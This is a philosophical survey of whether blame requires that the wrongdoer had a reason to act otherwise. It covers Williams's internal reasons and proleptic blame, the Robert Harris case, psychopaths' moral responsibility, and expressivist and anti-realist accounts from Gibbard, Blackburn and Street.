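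Scanlon also objected to what Williams's view implies about our own reasons, as opposed to the husband's. As Skorupski quotes him, the implication that these are all contingent on our motivations "rings false". A woman who has promised to visit her father thinks about him and the promise, not about her own psychology. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, replies on Williams's behalf that she doesn't have to think about her psychology. Her concern for her father may be what makes the promise a reason for her, even though she never thinks about this concern when deciding what to do, just as we need eyes to see even though they don't appear in what we see.

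That accounts for how deliberation feels. But the woman would probably say that she would still have a reason to visit her father even if she stopped caring about him, and Williams has to say that she might be wrong. Scanlon thought that his remaining disagreement with a suitably modified version of Williams's view did not matter much.

### Blame that supplies the missing reason

Williams thought we go on talking as if the husband had a reason to be kinder, even if he had none, because blame rests partly on a fiction. We treat people as if they already had ethical reasons, and by doing so we try to recruit them into a community whose members share those reasons. Often there is no fiction, because the person had the reason and ignored it. In some other cases he didn't have it, but blame can help to give it to him. Williams called this kind of blame proleptic, which means roughly that it treats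 something as already there before it is.

Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, explains how this works with the example of a man who barges into a colleague's office without knocking. He doesn't care at all about other people's privacy, but he wants his colleague's respect because he respects her. She blames him just as she would blame someone who had forgotten his manners, and he learns from this that her respect depends on how he treats her privacy. He now wants to avoid doing it again. He can reach the decision to knock by deliberating from his wish for her respect, so he has an internal reason to knock. In time he may come to care about privacy for its own sake. Fricker and Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, have since developed the idea, and Sobel has criticised it.

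Tsai admits that knocking to keep a colleague's good opinion is only second best. He compares the man to a child who shares his toys to avoid being sent out of the room and may later learn to share because it is fair. The comparison makes the mechanism believable, since most of us probably learned some of our morals this way.

It is less clear that the mechanism justifies the blame itself. The colleague blames the man for something he has already done, and a reason he acquires afterwards can't show that he should have acted differently. If he already had a reason, because he wanted her respect and would lose some of it by barging in, then her blame informs him of that reason and doesn't create a new one. That reason also concerns his standing with her, whereas her complaint is about her privacy. So the mechanism mainly shows that blame can be useful, not that the man was a fitting target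 of it.

The mechanism also requires the man to find out that his colleague blames him. But people often blame in silence, and they blame those who have died or moved away. Gardner distinguishes blame from reproach, which is blame conveyed to the person blamed. Reproach can have an aim, such as making someone behave better, and we can judge it by how well it achieves that aim. Gardner thinks that blame itself, as an attitude, has no aim and should be judged by whether it fits its object. If this is right, Williams explained why it is often worth reproaching people who don't yet share our concerns, but not why a tenant should go on blaming a landlord who has died.

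Skorupski raises a different problem. Suppose the man in the office has read Williams and agrees with him. When his colleague blames him for something he had no reason to avoid, he will conclude that she is a poor judge of who deserves blame. He will then respect her less in this respect, and her blame will influence him less. So proleptic blame seems to work best on people who don't accept Williams's account of it. Williams knew that blame tends to fail when people see it only as a tool, because they feel manipulated and resent it. Queloz (2022), in *A Shelter from Luck*, argues that we can understand what blame is for without losing faith in it, as long as we also have other reasons for blaming people. That is plausible when the person really had a reason to act better, but less so when the blamer has to pretend he did.

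The mechanism depends on a motive that blame can appeal to, and people in the hard cases lack one. If the husband cares neither about his wife nor about the respect of anyone who would condemn him, blame can't move him to treat her better, and Williams placed such people beyond blame. The landlord may be one of them. He may well want respect, but from other landlords who admire his methods, and their respect would encourage him to cheat more.

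Skorupski thinks that Williams drew this line in the wrong place. He holds that the ability to recognise moral reasons, not a desire for respect, makes someone a moral agent. He imagines that Mary goes out of her way to help Tom, who has no sense of gratitude and is baffled by the idea. If we said that Tom has a reason to thank her but can't see it, we could say the same about a wounded bird that a gardener has nursed, and nobody thinks the bird has a reason to thank the gardener. Skorupski suggests that a fact gives someone a reason only if he can recognise it as one, though he need not be moved by it.

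If the landlord can see that the tenants' hardship counts against cheating them, and cheats them anyway without a qualm, then Skorupski can say that the landlord has a reason to stop and is to blame for not stopping. But if he is as baffled by their complaints as Tom is by gratitude, he has no such reason. The story doesn't specify which sort of man he is, so people who disagree about him may be imagining different men.

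Skorupski expects us to find the verdict on Tom disconcerting, because Tom is otherwise so like us and we want every reason to apply to every human being. Modern morality, as he describes it, treats everyone as equally open to blame. So someone who insists that Tom had a reason to thank Mary may be refusing to leave him out. That refusal is respectful, and it may be better for Tom than having people manage him, but wanting to include him doesn't show that he had the reason.

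### Expecting less from blame

Williams accepted these limits because he thought people had come to expect too much of blame. He attacked what he called the morality system, an outlook he found in its purest form in Kant and, less consistently, in almost all of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* lists some of its principles: moral obligations are inescapable, only another obligation can outweigh an obligation, and nobody can excuse himself by saying he would rather not take part.

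Queloz argues in *A Shelter from Luck* that the point of this system is to protect people from bad luck. Some people are more talented, healthy or loved than others, which is unfair. It would be comforting if the most important thing, being a good person, were equally open to everyone. But this requires everyone to have a motive for acting well, whatever their upbringing and temperament, and it requires us to blame people only for what is in their power.

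The system requires the husband to have had a moral reason available to him, whatever he is like, and Williams denied that he must have had one. Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, calls Williams's view of reasons the key to his criticism of moral theory. The view puts some callous people beyond blame, which someone who wants ultimate fairness will see as a serious flaw. Williams thought that no practice of blame could be fair in that way, so he did not need to attribute to the husband a reason he lacked.

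But Williams didn't want to get rid of blame. According to Queloz, he thought communities need blame to bring children and newcomers into a shared way of life, and that blame requires only a modest idea of what people do voluntarily. Roughly, we do something voluntarily if we do it intentionally and in a normal state of mind. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus admits that he left a storeroom door ajar, which let his father's enemies get at the weapons. Odysseus has good reason to care whether his son meant to do it, and he can find out without a theory of free will.

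Williams also thought that the morality system pays so much attention to blame that it neglects other responses. In a passage that Gardner quotes, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. People will rightly try to comfort him, but we would have doubts about a driver who too easily came to feel like a mere spectator. What he did matters to him, and should, even though nobody blames him. The neglected wife may despise her husband and leave him without first settling whether he had a reason to treat her better.

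This modest idea of the voluntary breaks down if we ask too much of it, for instance whether a person also intended to become someone who could want such things. Williams thought we should not pursue such questions. The landlord whose partner secretly made him ruthless cheats his tenants intentionally. It is harder to say whether he does so in a normal state of mind, because ruthlessness is now his normal state and his partner caused it.

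## 1987 to today: people who seem to lack moral concern

The landlord, the contented gangster and the man who neglects his wife are invented, so we can stipulate that nothing would make them care. In 1987 the American philosopher Gary Watson discussed a real murderer, whose life he knew from newspaper reports. His essay, which appeared in French as *La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (2012), is sympathetic to Strawson, but Watson thought the case raised two doubts about Strawson's account of blame. One was that the man seemed beyond the reach of any moral demand, and the other was that we might have turned out like him.

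### Robert Harris

On 5 July 1978, Robert Harris, 25, and his brother Daniel, 18, wanted a car for a bank robbery. They took one from two sixteen-year-olds, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, who were eating lunch in it on their way to fish. Harris told the boys he wouldn't hurt them and promised to leave them some money. One of them wished him luck. As they walked away, he shot Mayeski in the back, chased Baker down a hill and shot him four times, then came back and shot Mayeski in the head. About fifteen minutes later, he was eating one of the boys' hamburgers. He told Daniel it would be funny to pose as policemen and break the news to the parents. On death row, other prisoners planned a party for the day of his execution.

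Harris seems as clear a case for blame as anyone could find, but he poses a problem for Watson's attempt to fill a gap in Strawson's theory. Strawson thought that we stop resenting people's ill will when they are, for instance, small children, although a small child can be quite malicious. Watson explained this by saying that to resent someone is to make a demand of them, which makes sense only if they can understand it. If it also made sense only when they might take it seriously, Harris would be excused too, since he refused interviews and told one of his sisters that he had chosen the road to hell and had nothing more to say. Extreme evil would then excuse people from blame, which is absurd.

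Watson concluded that we can make demands of people who will never listen. Harris differs from a child because he knows what he is rejecting, and his refusal to talk makes people angrier with him. Michael McKenna defended Strawson along similar lines in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998). According to Wallace's *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil* (2019), McKenna argued that Harris must understand our values to mock them. Harris's joke about the parents supports this, since he could hardly have found it funny without knowing how such news affects people.

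Robert H. Wallace (not the R. Jay Wallace who criticised Scanlon) adds that we may give up on reproaching Harris and still hold him blameworthy. He compares Harris to Charles, a boy who cheats at baseball and doesn't mind when the others call him out. Eventually they stop penalising him and don't let him play, but they haven't decided that the rules don't apply to him. This seems right, and it suggests that a man can be both one of Williams's hard cases and a fitting target of blame, even if there is no point in telling him so.

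The second doubt comes from Harris's childhood, which his sister Barbara described. Their father, a violent alcoholic, kicked their mother in the stomach when she was six and a half months pregnant, and she gave birth to Robert that night. The father denied that the boy was his. The mother came to hate Robert and pushed him away or hit him when he tried to touch her. Robert cried at *Bambi*. At 14 he went to a federal youth prison for stealing a car, where, his sister said, he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself. Later he tortured cats and dogs and laughed about it.

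Nothing in the story of Harris's childhood suggests that he wasn't cruel. It also doesn't reveal an incapacity that we hadn't noticed, because the murders already showed how little other people's lives meant to him. Watson thought that the story makes the murders less surprising but not inevitable, since other people survive childhoods nearly as bad. He thought that it leaves us with sympathy for the boy and antipathy towards the man, and that we can't combine these into one coherent response. It also makes us suspect that we might have become just as vile with such a childhood, so we feel less entitled to blame him.

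McKenna's reply that the people we are now could not become like Harris misses Watson's point, which was about what we would have become if we had grown up as Harris did. His better reply is that the emotions we have may differ from those that would be appropriate, so someone may feel too sorry for Harris to resent him even though resentment would be fitting. On this view, Watson's second doubt is mainly about our right to judge. But as Wallace notes, followers of Strawson can't treat that as a side issue, because they think that being responsible just is being an appropriate target of attitudes like resentment. If nobody were in a position to blame Harris, they would have to say that he isn't blameworthy.

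### Psychopaths

Harris apparently understood what he was rejecting, but psychopaths may not, and much of the later debate has been about them. Clinicians identify psychopathy with a 20-item checklist, which they complete from an interview and the person's case history. According to *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, psychopaths are typically charming on the surface, manipulative and remorseless, and lack empathy. Philosophers usually discuss a simplified figure who is generally rational but can't see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Conclusions about this figure don't automatically apply to every prisoner who scores high on the checklist.

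*Responsibility status of the psychopath* presents the psychopath as a case on which two camps disagree. One camp thinks that a general ability to reason and govern oneself is enough for moral responsibility. The other thinks that a responsible person must also be able to grasp moral reasons and respond to them.

R. Jay Wallace, who belongs to the second camp, thinks it unfair to hold people to moral demands that they lack the power to understand and act on, much as it would be unfair to blame a man who can't read for ignoring a sign. Watson came to a similar view of psychopaths. He thought they can be cruel, but that it makes no sense to hold them to moral demands, because they lack the capacity for mutual recognition.

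Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert think that the psychopath's contempt for other people is enough to justify blaming him. In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) imagines two people who knowingly injure you because it helps them get what they want. Neither considers whether this is justified. One of them could have seen that it was wrong, and the other, a psychopath, could not. Since both foresaw the same injury, had the same motive and acted as if your pain didn't count, Talbert sees no good reason to resent only the first.

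An obvious objection is that this would make too many creatures blameworthy. Watson imagined a creature called Psychlops, whose only practical thoughts are about which things taste good. If it eats you, it "judges" in a minimal sense that your death doesn't matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. Talbert answers, as Watson did, that psychopaths are far more sophisticated. They live among us as colleagues and relatives, and they can set out to frustrate other people's aims just because those aims belong to other people.

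Dana Nelkin isn't persuaded. She thinks that a psychopath fails to respect people, as Psychlops does, but that he would have to understand what he was disregarding in order to *dis*respect them. She supports this with the example of a friendlier psychopath, who enjoys beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing other people have a good time. He likes to give them pleasure, but he doesn't do it for their sake, so Nelkin wouldn't call him kind. By the same reasoning, she thinks, a psychopath who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel.

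Talbert suspects that the beer and cigarettes partly explain why we feel no gratitude towards the man. If he enjoyed opera and providing others with a nice glass of wine, we might well feel something like gratitude. When a stranger helps us and says that it was his pleasure, we still thank him, even if we think he is telling the truth. And if "resentment" strictly applies only to people who can understand morality, Talbert thinks we can have a very similar emotion towards a rational agent who deliberately sets himself against us. This last point makes the dispute look partly verbal, though it still matters whether the similar emotion could justify everything resentment is supposed to justify, such as thinking that someone deserves to suffer.

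Talbert's best argument applies Nelkin's reasoning to ordinary wrongdoers. Nelkin says that the really objectionable wrongdoer is aware of a moral fact and doesn't care. But many ordinary wrongdoers don't think about morality at the time. They have the capacity to understand that they are acting wrongly but don't use it, so, like the psychopath, they don't knowingly reject anything. If blame requires a knowing rejection, neither can be blamed. The capacity view seems to need R. Jay Wallace's argument from fairness instead. An ordinary thoughtless person could have noticed that he was hurting someone for no good reason, and this makes it fairer to blame him, whether or not it makes his attitude any worse.

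### What psychopaths know about rules

Psychologists have tried to find out whether psychopaths understand moral rules by adapting a test for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even with the teacher's permission. They treat the rule about talking, but not the rule about hitting, as a convention that an authority can change.

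Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reviews the main results. In 1995 James Blair gave the task to a small sample of incarcerated psychopaths, who did not reliably separate moral from conventional rules. Strangely, they tended to treat every rule like the rule about hitting, and said that breaking it was wrong even if an authority allowed it. Blair thought they wanted to seem reformed in the hope of early release. Other writers have pointed out that one could just as well conclude that psychopaths see every rule as a moral rule. In 2010 Dolan and Fullam used the youth version of the psychopathy checklist and found that young people with high scores could tell moral from conventional offences, but could not reliably use the test about authority to do so.

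In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to look good. They gave participants a list of offences, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and had them sort the list. Participants could no longer make a good impression by calling everything seriously wrong. Psychopathy made no difference to overall performance on this test, and the researchers concluded that psychopaths' moral knowledge was intact. However, participants with high scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in people's answers.

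Levy thinks that Aharoni and colleagues changed the task. Blair's participants had to say what they themselves thought wrong, whereas Aharoni's, on Levy's reading, had to predict what normal people would think, knowing that exactly half the items belonged in each group. An anthropologist could do this for a tribe whose morality she rejects. So good performance shows that someone knows how other people classify offences, and perhaps that he is clever, but not that he agrees with them.

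Poor performance is also hard to interpret, because the test combines several features that don't always occur together. Pinching someone hurts him, but is less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. A boxer can give another boxer permission to hit him, but the rule against hitting people is surely moral. In other studies that Levy cites, psychopaths scored low on questions about harm and fairness but normally or nearly normally on questions about authority, loyalty and purity, which suggests that their moral understanding is uneven rather than absent.

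None of these tests measures whether the person taking it cares. The landlord, who would go on cheating his tenants, would probably get full marks. He knows that cheating them isn't like wearing the wrong tie, and he could explain the difference to a student.

Levy nevertheless thinks that we should blame many psychopaths less. He holds that how much blame an act deserves depends on what the agent intended and which considerations the agent ignored. A psychopath in a slave society might not bother to help hunt down a runaway slave. He would be breaking a rule that everyone around him considers moral, and we don't object. Levy argues that when the psychopath breaks a genuine moral rule, he again sees only a rule that other people take seriously.

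But a psychopath who robs someone can usually see that he is hurting his victim, and Talbert would say that we resent his indifference to this. Levy replies that a psychopath doesn't grasp what is distinctive about harming a person. A person has plans for the future, and some psychopaths seem hardly able to imagine their own. One prisoner said that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he wasn't qualified for any of these jobs. Another felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy admits that this argument may not cover psychopaths with successful careers. It certainly doesn't cover the landlord, who plans years ahead and chooses tenants whose plans he can exploit.

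### Blameworthy in one sense and not in another

David Shoemaker tries to accommodate both camps by dividing responsibility into three kinds. Someone is responsible for an action in the sense of *attributability* if it expresses his character, in the sense of *answerability* if we can assess the judgements behind it, and in the sense of *accountability* if he is an appropriate target of resentment and indignation for it. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, which draws on Shoemaker's work, treats psychopaths as clearly responsible in the attributability sense, because their actions reflect stable vices. It identifies accountability as the kind that matters for criminal punishment. Shoemaker denies that psychopaths are accountable.

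This division explains why people feel torn about blaming psychopaths. A psychopath's business partner can call him treacherous, stop trusting him and warn others, all in response to what he is really like. On Scanlon's account, this would already be blame. Shoemaker's opponents think nothing more is needed for resentment, so anyone who is really cruel is also accountable for his cruelty.

Shoemaker has to explain why a lack of feeling for others should excuse someone from resentment. If a psychopath can't see that his victim's distress counts against what he is doing, he has a plausible excuse, but it isn't obvious why a lack of feeling would stop him from seeing this. If he does see it but is unmoved, his lack of feeling easily explains why, but it then looks much less like an excuse, since we blame plenty of people who are unmoved by what they know they ought to do.

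Wieland and Vanderveen (2023), in *Indifference as excuse*, accept that indifference can excuse, and not only in psychopaths. Their example is Solomon, a philosophy professor who thinks that women are worse at abstract thought and doesn't read, invite or hire them. Nomy Arpaly holds that the more indifferent a wrongdoer is, the more blame he deserves. Wieland and Vanderveen argue against her that he deserves less, at least where blame is a way of engaging with someone as a person. Such blame means thinking or saying, "You shouldn't have done A! I expected more of you."

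Wieland and Vanderveen hold that what we can expect of someone depends on what he cares about. One version of Solomon loves the old boys' network and can't imagine anything better. Another has treated women unfairly all his life and can't bear to admit it. The second Solomon is at least partly sensitive to what is wrong with his conduct, and he might change if someone told him kindly that his colleagues had made similar mistakes. The same message would not change the first. So we can expect more of the second, and he is more blameworthy, even though the first is the worse man. We may still feel contempt for the first and let other people know that his behaviour is unacceptable. They call this "detached" blame, a term they take from Elinor Mason's 2019 book *Ways to Be Blameworthy*.

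Mason had argued that ordinary blame reminds wrongdoers of their own values, and so is pointless if they don't share ours. Wieland and Vanderveen object that it can be just as pointless to reproach someone who knows he acted wrongly but hates criticism and always denies everything, yet this doesn't excuse him. In their view, when we blame someone, we appeal to his motivation to do the right thing for its own sake, and respect him as someone who has it, whether or not the blame works.

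Wieland and Vanderveen admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. It resembles Harman's result that a killer with some conscience is open to a complaint that a colder killer escapes. It also relies on the word "expect". A mother may have stopped expecting her son to tell her the truth, in the sense of predicting it, and still think he owes it to her. Wieland and Vanderveen say they mean more than prediction, and grant that in a sense we expect everyone not to be sexist. But they deny that this general expectation amounts to blame. The woman whom Solomon wouldn't hire could reasonably ask why it doesn't. She is complaining about how he treated her, and part of her complaint is that he never cared.

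### Why this matters to anti-realists

The view that ill will is enough for blame doesn't require that the wrongdoer had a reason to act differently. So an anti-realist who thinks that reasons depend on desires can accept it, give up the principle that blame implies reasons, and still blame the landlord.

Talbert's wording should appeal to such an anti-realist. He writes that the psychopath dismisses considerations "that are, for me, morally significant", which ties their significance to the person doing the blaming. But he also suggests that to resent someone is to think that he treated you, without justification, in a way you didn't deserve. An error theorist will say this thought is never correct, however much ill will the landlord bears his tenants.

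If the capacity view requires an ability to respond to moral reasons, it is more awkward for someone who ties reasons to desires. If the landlord has no moral reasons, it is unclear what he would be responding to. The view is less awkward if he only has to understand what people demand of him and be able to comply. He understands their demands well enough to know which tenants can't enforce them, and he could stop cheating tomorrow if he wanted to.

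## 1990 to today: blame that rests on the blamer's own values

Anti-realists about value can deny that the landlord's reasons depend on what the landlord wants. Allan Gibbard did so in his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. According to Nye's *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* (2022), Gibbard held that to judge someone blameworthy for an act is to judge that it is fitting for him to feel guilty about it and for other people to be angry with him. Gibbard was an expressivist. On his view, a tenant who thinks it fitting to be angry with the landlord accepts norms, roughly rules about how to act and feel, on which such anger makes sense. When she calls the anger fitting, she expresses her acceptance of those norms rather than describing a further fact about the anger.

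### Guilt, anger and the landlord's reasons

People can have a feeling without accepting norms that support it. Nye imagines breaking a friend's lamp despite being careful. He feels guilty but thinks his guilt makes no sense. Conversely, a tenant may think anger at the landlord would be fitting but be too tired to feel it.

An act can also be wrong without being blameworthy. If a man lashes out in grief at a friend offering condolences, he acts wrongly, but his grief may excuse him. Gibbard concluded that "wrong" needs its own definition. Samuel Mason (2023), in *Morality and Blame*, defends a definition similar to Gibbard's, on which an act is wrong if it violates standards that people would be blameworthy for violating without an excuse. This definition doesn't settle whether not caring is an excuse. Wieland and Vanderveen think it is a partial excuse, and an expressivist can treat this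 as a moral view, which the tenants would have to answer with moral arguments.

Suppose a tenant says the landlord had a reason not to cheat her. She accepts norms that count her hardship against cheating, even when the landlord doesn't care about it. If she had instead accepted a norm on which people need to consider only what they would care about if fully informed, she would have agreed with subjectivists about reasons. So an expressivist can treat subjectivism about reasons as a rival view about how to live, which the tenant is free to reject.

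Gibbard later explained this in terms of decisions. His slogan, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes it, is "Thinking what I ought to do is thinking what to do". We can think this way about somebody else's situation as well as our own. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard says that he can't stand asparagus, while his wife loves it. When he asks himself how to feel about eating it if he were his wife, with her tastes, he settles on loving it. But when he imagines being someone who enjoys torture, his response is "I demand a change". In the same way, a tenant can imagine being the landlord, with the landlord's indifference, and decide to return the deposits in that situation. On Gibbard's view, making that decision is thinking that the landlord ought to return them, even if the thought doesn't move the landlord at all.

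Williams would accuse the tenant of bluff if she also called the landlord irrational, but she needn't do so. She can admit that he would never reach her decision by deliberating from what he cares about. She only denies that he must be able to arrive at a consideration through such deliberation for it to be a reason for him. She and Williams could agree completely about the landlord's psychology.

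Nye tries to show that wrong acts always come with reasons against them, simply because of what "wrong" means. Applied to the landlord, his argument is roughly this:

1. To judge that it is wrong to cheat is to judge that it is fitting to feel obligated not to.
2. Part of feeling obligated not to cheat is being motivated not to. So whatever makes the feeling fitting also makes the motivation fitting.
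3. Whatever makes it fitting to be motivated to do something is a reason to do it.
4. So if it was wrong of the landlord to cheat, he had a reason not to, whatever he cared about.

Nye defends the third step by pointing out that we control our actions through our motives, so thinking about what to do is largely thinking about what to aim at. A subjectivist could accept this and insist that the only fitting motives for the landlord are those that serve his own informed concerns. But the first two steps would then imply that the landlord did nothing wrong, a conclusion many subjectivists want to avoid. They can avoid it only by defining "wrong" differently. Nye thinks the reasons against wrongdoing are always conclusive, while Mason concludes only that they are always strong.

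### Would cruelty be wrong if we approved of it?

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn holds that moral judgements express our attitudes, but that cruelty would still be wrong even if we came to like it. He calls his position quasi-realism, because he starts with attitudes and tries to show that people who have them are entitled to talk as realists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* explains that someone with such a view can hold that "Stealing is wrong" has the underlying structure "Stealing: Boo!" and still let people say that stealing would remain wrong whatever anyone thought of it.

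As Erdur explains in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, Blackburn thinks that "the wrongness of cruelty depends on our attitudes" can only be a moral claim. It means that our disapproval is part of what makes cruelty wrong, which is false. Kicking a dog for fun is wrong because it hurts the dog. If we imagine a world in which everybody enjoys kicking dogs, we judge it by our actual attitudes, and we see dogs in pain and people who have become worse. By the same reasoning, the landlord's cheating would still be wrong if the whole town came to admire him for it.

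The tenants aren't talking about their own attitudes when they call the cheating wrong. Gibbard makes a similar point about jokes. If I say "It's funny" and you don't laugh, I can retreat to "At least it's funny to me". Only the second remark is about me. If a tenant's complaint only reported her disapproval, the landlord could agree that she disapproves, and they would have nothing left to argue about.

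Blackburn's critics reply that there is also a non-moral question about what it would take for a moral judgement to be true. They think anti-realists make moral truth depend on us in this second, non-moral sense, whatever they say about dogs. Blackburn denies that there is such a sense. He has at least shown that expressivists don't have to approve of cruelty in worlds where it is popular. It is harder to say whether he has given realists everything they wanted, because they can't easily describe what is missing without using words he also claims the right to use.

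Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023) has a character much like the landlord, a man who makes his living by scamming people out of their bank accounts. Blackburn's expressivist condemns the scammer but grants that he knew what he wanted and may have pursued it with considerable skill: "It is his heart that is wrong, not his head." Like Foot, Blackburn can condemn such a man without calling him irrational.

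### The perfectly consistent Caligula

Gibbard also introduced a harder case than the landlord's. His Caligula values torture for its own sake, has his facts right and holds perfectly consistent values.

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, is an anti-realist who does tie reasons to the agent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) sets out her view, which she calls constructivism. On this view, a fact is a reason for me to do something if my judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of my other judgements about reasons. Kantian constructivists think such scrutiny would lead every possible agent to certain moral values, such as respect for human dignity. Street follows Hume in thinking there are no values that every possible agent must share. So on her view a consistent Caligula is possible, and he has no reason to stop torturing people.

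Street has four replies to people who find this repugnant. Real people's values are hardly ever in such perfect harmony. If we imagined Caligula in full detail, it would probably seem less strange that he has such reasons. His reasons are not ours, so we can still condemn him. And we would be within our rights to stop him.

The first two replies work better for Caligula than for the landlord. Imagining a mind organised around torture takes some effort, and we may end up feeling that we are dealing with another species. The landlord only wants money and doesn't mind who loses it, and he doesn't need an unusual mind to be consistent.

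The third reply lets Street justify a good deal of blame. On her theory, whether a tenant has reason to resent the landlord depends on the tenant's judgements, not on his. If the tenant thinks contempt for her interests is a reason for resentment, and still thinks so after reflection, she has such a reason. She can also stop trusting him and warn other people. But suppose she also judges it unfair to resent a person for doing what he had no reason not to do. If Street persuades her that the landlord had no reason to act otherwise, her resentment no longer withstands scrutiny. So Street can justify blame by people who don't accept the principle that blame implies reasons, but apparently not by people who do.

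Guilt also poses a problem for Street's view. Gibbard defined blameworthiness by two feelings, the wrongdoer's guilt and other people's anger. On Street's view, the tenants can have reason to be angry while the landlord has no reason to feel guilty, because nothing in his outlook supports it. Street can therefore call him blameworthy in Gibbard's sense only if guilt can be fitting for someone who has no reason to feel it.

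Gibbard doesn't have this problem. He says he is certain that he mustn't torture a person for amusement, even if he would find it amusing. This covers the case in which he is Caligula, so he can say that Caligula ought to stop and has reason to, and that guilt would be fitting. He can say all this without finding a mistake in Caligula's logic or any hidden kindness in him.

Street thinks that anyone who says torture is wrong whatever people think of it must explain how evolution gave us the right attitudes and not Caligula's. She first raised this problem for realists, and later for Gibbard and Blackburn too. Blackburn answers that we can assess our attitudes only by relying on other attitudes. He values sympathy and can see why evolution might have favoured it, so he thinks evolution did well in this case. Caligula could say the same about cruelty. Blackburn would presumably reply that Caligula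 would be wrong. He can consistently say this, but it won't reassure anyone who worries that our own values are the bad ones.

### Preferences and demands

A critic may object that this talk of norms hides a simple conflict of preferences. The landlord wants to keep the deposits, the tenants want them back, and when the tenants call him blameworthy they are only imposing their preference on him.

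"Preference" is a misleading word for the tenants' attitude. If I prefer tea, I don't mind that you drink coffee or that I might have liked it myself. The tenants mind how the landlord treats other people, and they would object to becoming like him. Disliking asparagus differs from condemning torture in the same way. The difference doesn't require an objective fact, but the tenants must really have this kind of attitude. Even then, making a demand doesn't show that it is worth taking seriously. Gibbard knew an Australian woman who abhorred wearing socks with sandals and didn't seem to regard this as a matter of taste, but he thought her view silly.

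The landlord can hardly complain about imposition either, since he imposed his own aims on the tenants when he took their money. A bystander who refuses to take sides favors the landlord in practice, because the landlord keeps the deposits. When Blackburn's realist asks who is to say that one person is right and another wrong, the quasi-realist answers, "we are!" The quasi-realist thinks that a relativist who says each side has its own truth is only avoiding a decision.

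But this doesn't fully answer the objection. The landlord may accept norms on which only fools lose their deposits and anger at him is mere envy. Expressivism gives no reason to prefer the tenants' norms to his. It explains what each side is doing when it condemns the other, but the tenants have to make the case against him themselves. Realists think the tenants are right, and that calling them right does more than express the tenants' norms again.

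### People who matter in themselves

In *Immoral Nihilism?* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, Richard Chappell makes a moral version of this complaint. He grants that anti-realists can be kind and can blame malevolent people. But he thinks they can't accept that other people matter in themselves, "from the point of view of the universe". For an anti-realist, people matter only to those who care about them, and those preferences could have been different. Chappell thinks there is something disreputable about this attitude. In his view, we owe people our regard because of the kind of beings they are, and it isn't a gift. If he is right, an anti-realist tenant is in an awkward position when she accuses her landlord of treating her interests as optional, because her own philosophy makes everybody's interests optional.

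One commenter on the post replied that Chappell had confused "subjective" with "optional". A person's opposition to sexual assault can be his own without being something he could drop on a whim. Another said that he wasn't the universe, and that its standards would seem far more optional to him than his own values. Chappell answered that he only meant that some things matter in the sense that any agent ought to care about them, whatever the agent's psychological quirks. A third commenter noticed that this weakens his case against expressivists, because they happily say the same thing, as they do about Caligula.

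So Chappell's argument requires that expressivists don't really believe what they say. He thinks they only go through the motions, by endorsing norms of treating people as if they mattered. A quasi-realist will deny that this differs from really believing that people matter. On the quasi-realist's view, that belief just is caring about people in a settled way, being horrified at the thought of treating them badly, and blaming those who do. Chappell finds this account of moral language hopeless. If he is right, his argument works, but it then depends on a theory of meaning, and someone who doesn't share that theory has no reason to feel morally ashamed.

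Specter of Reason's *Is moral anti-realism immoral?* asks how Chappell, a consequentialist, can object to anti-realists who act just as realists do. Chappell answers that he judges acts by their consequences, but that whether an attitude is fitting is a separate question. This is reasonable, and anyone who distinguishes blameworthy people from people whom it is useful to blame has to say something similar. It also means that the charge is about how anti-realists regard people, and another of Chappell's commenters described an anti-realist who fares rather well against it. This man is heartbroken because arguments for error theory have persuaded him that nobody really matters, and he goes on treating people as if they did.

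Erdur argues that the moral objection to anti-realism also applies to realism. Anti-realists, as she defines them, hold that genocide is ultimately wrong because we judge it to be, and she agrees with the usual objection that this is the wrong reason. But she thinks realists also give the wrong reason when they say that genocide is ultimately wrong because an independent reality dictates that it is. If a genocide involved all the same suffering but no independent reality forbade it, surely it would still be wrong.

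A realist may object that moral truths are necessary, so we can't suppose them absent. Erdur replies with the example of someone who thinks that genocide is wrong ultimately because 2 plus 2 equals 4. We can ask "What if it didn't?", even though it couldn't fail to, as a way of asking what arithmetic has to do with genocide. Erdur is likewise asking what an independent moral reality has to do with it. She advises saying that genocide is wrong because of the suffering and loss, and stopping there. Blackburn makes a related point in his dialogue when he says that realists have one thought too many. He responds to horrible deeds directly with horror, while they first appeal to a world of moral facts.

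This argument depends heavily on the word "dictates". A realist can say that suffering makes genocide wrong, and that the wrongness is independent of us because suffering would make genocide wrong whatever we thought. On this view, independence isn't a second reason why genocide is wrong, just as the independence of arithmetic isn't a reason why two and two make four. Erdur doubts that a claim about the nature of wrongness can be morally neutral in this way, but she admits that she hasn't shown it to be impossible. If it is possible, expressivists are entitled to the same defence. They can say that attitudes explain what we are doing when we call genocide wrong, and that suffering explains why it is wrong.

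### When is blame legitimate?

A tenant may still ask whether her blame is legitimate. An expressivist would naturally tell her that it is if she accepts and can defend norms that support it. This explains why some blame is not legitimate. If the landlord returned her deposit and the bank lost it, her own norms don't support her anger at him.

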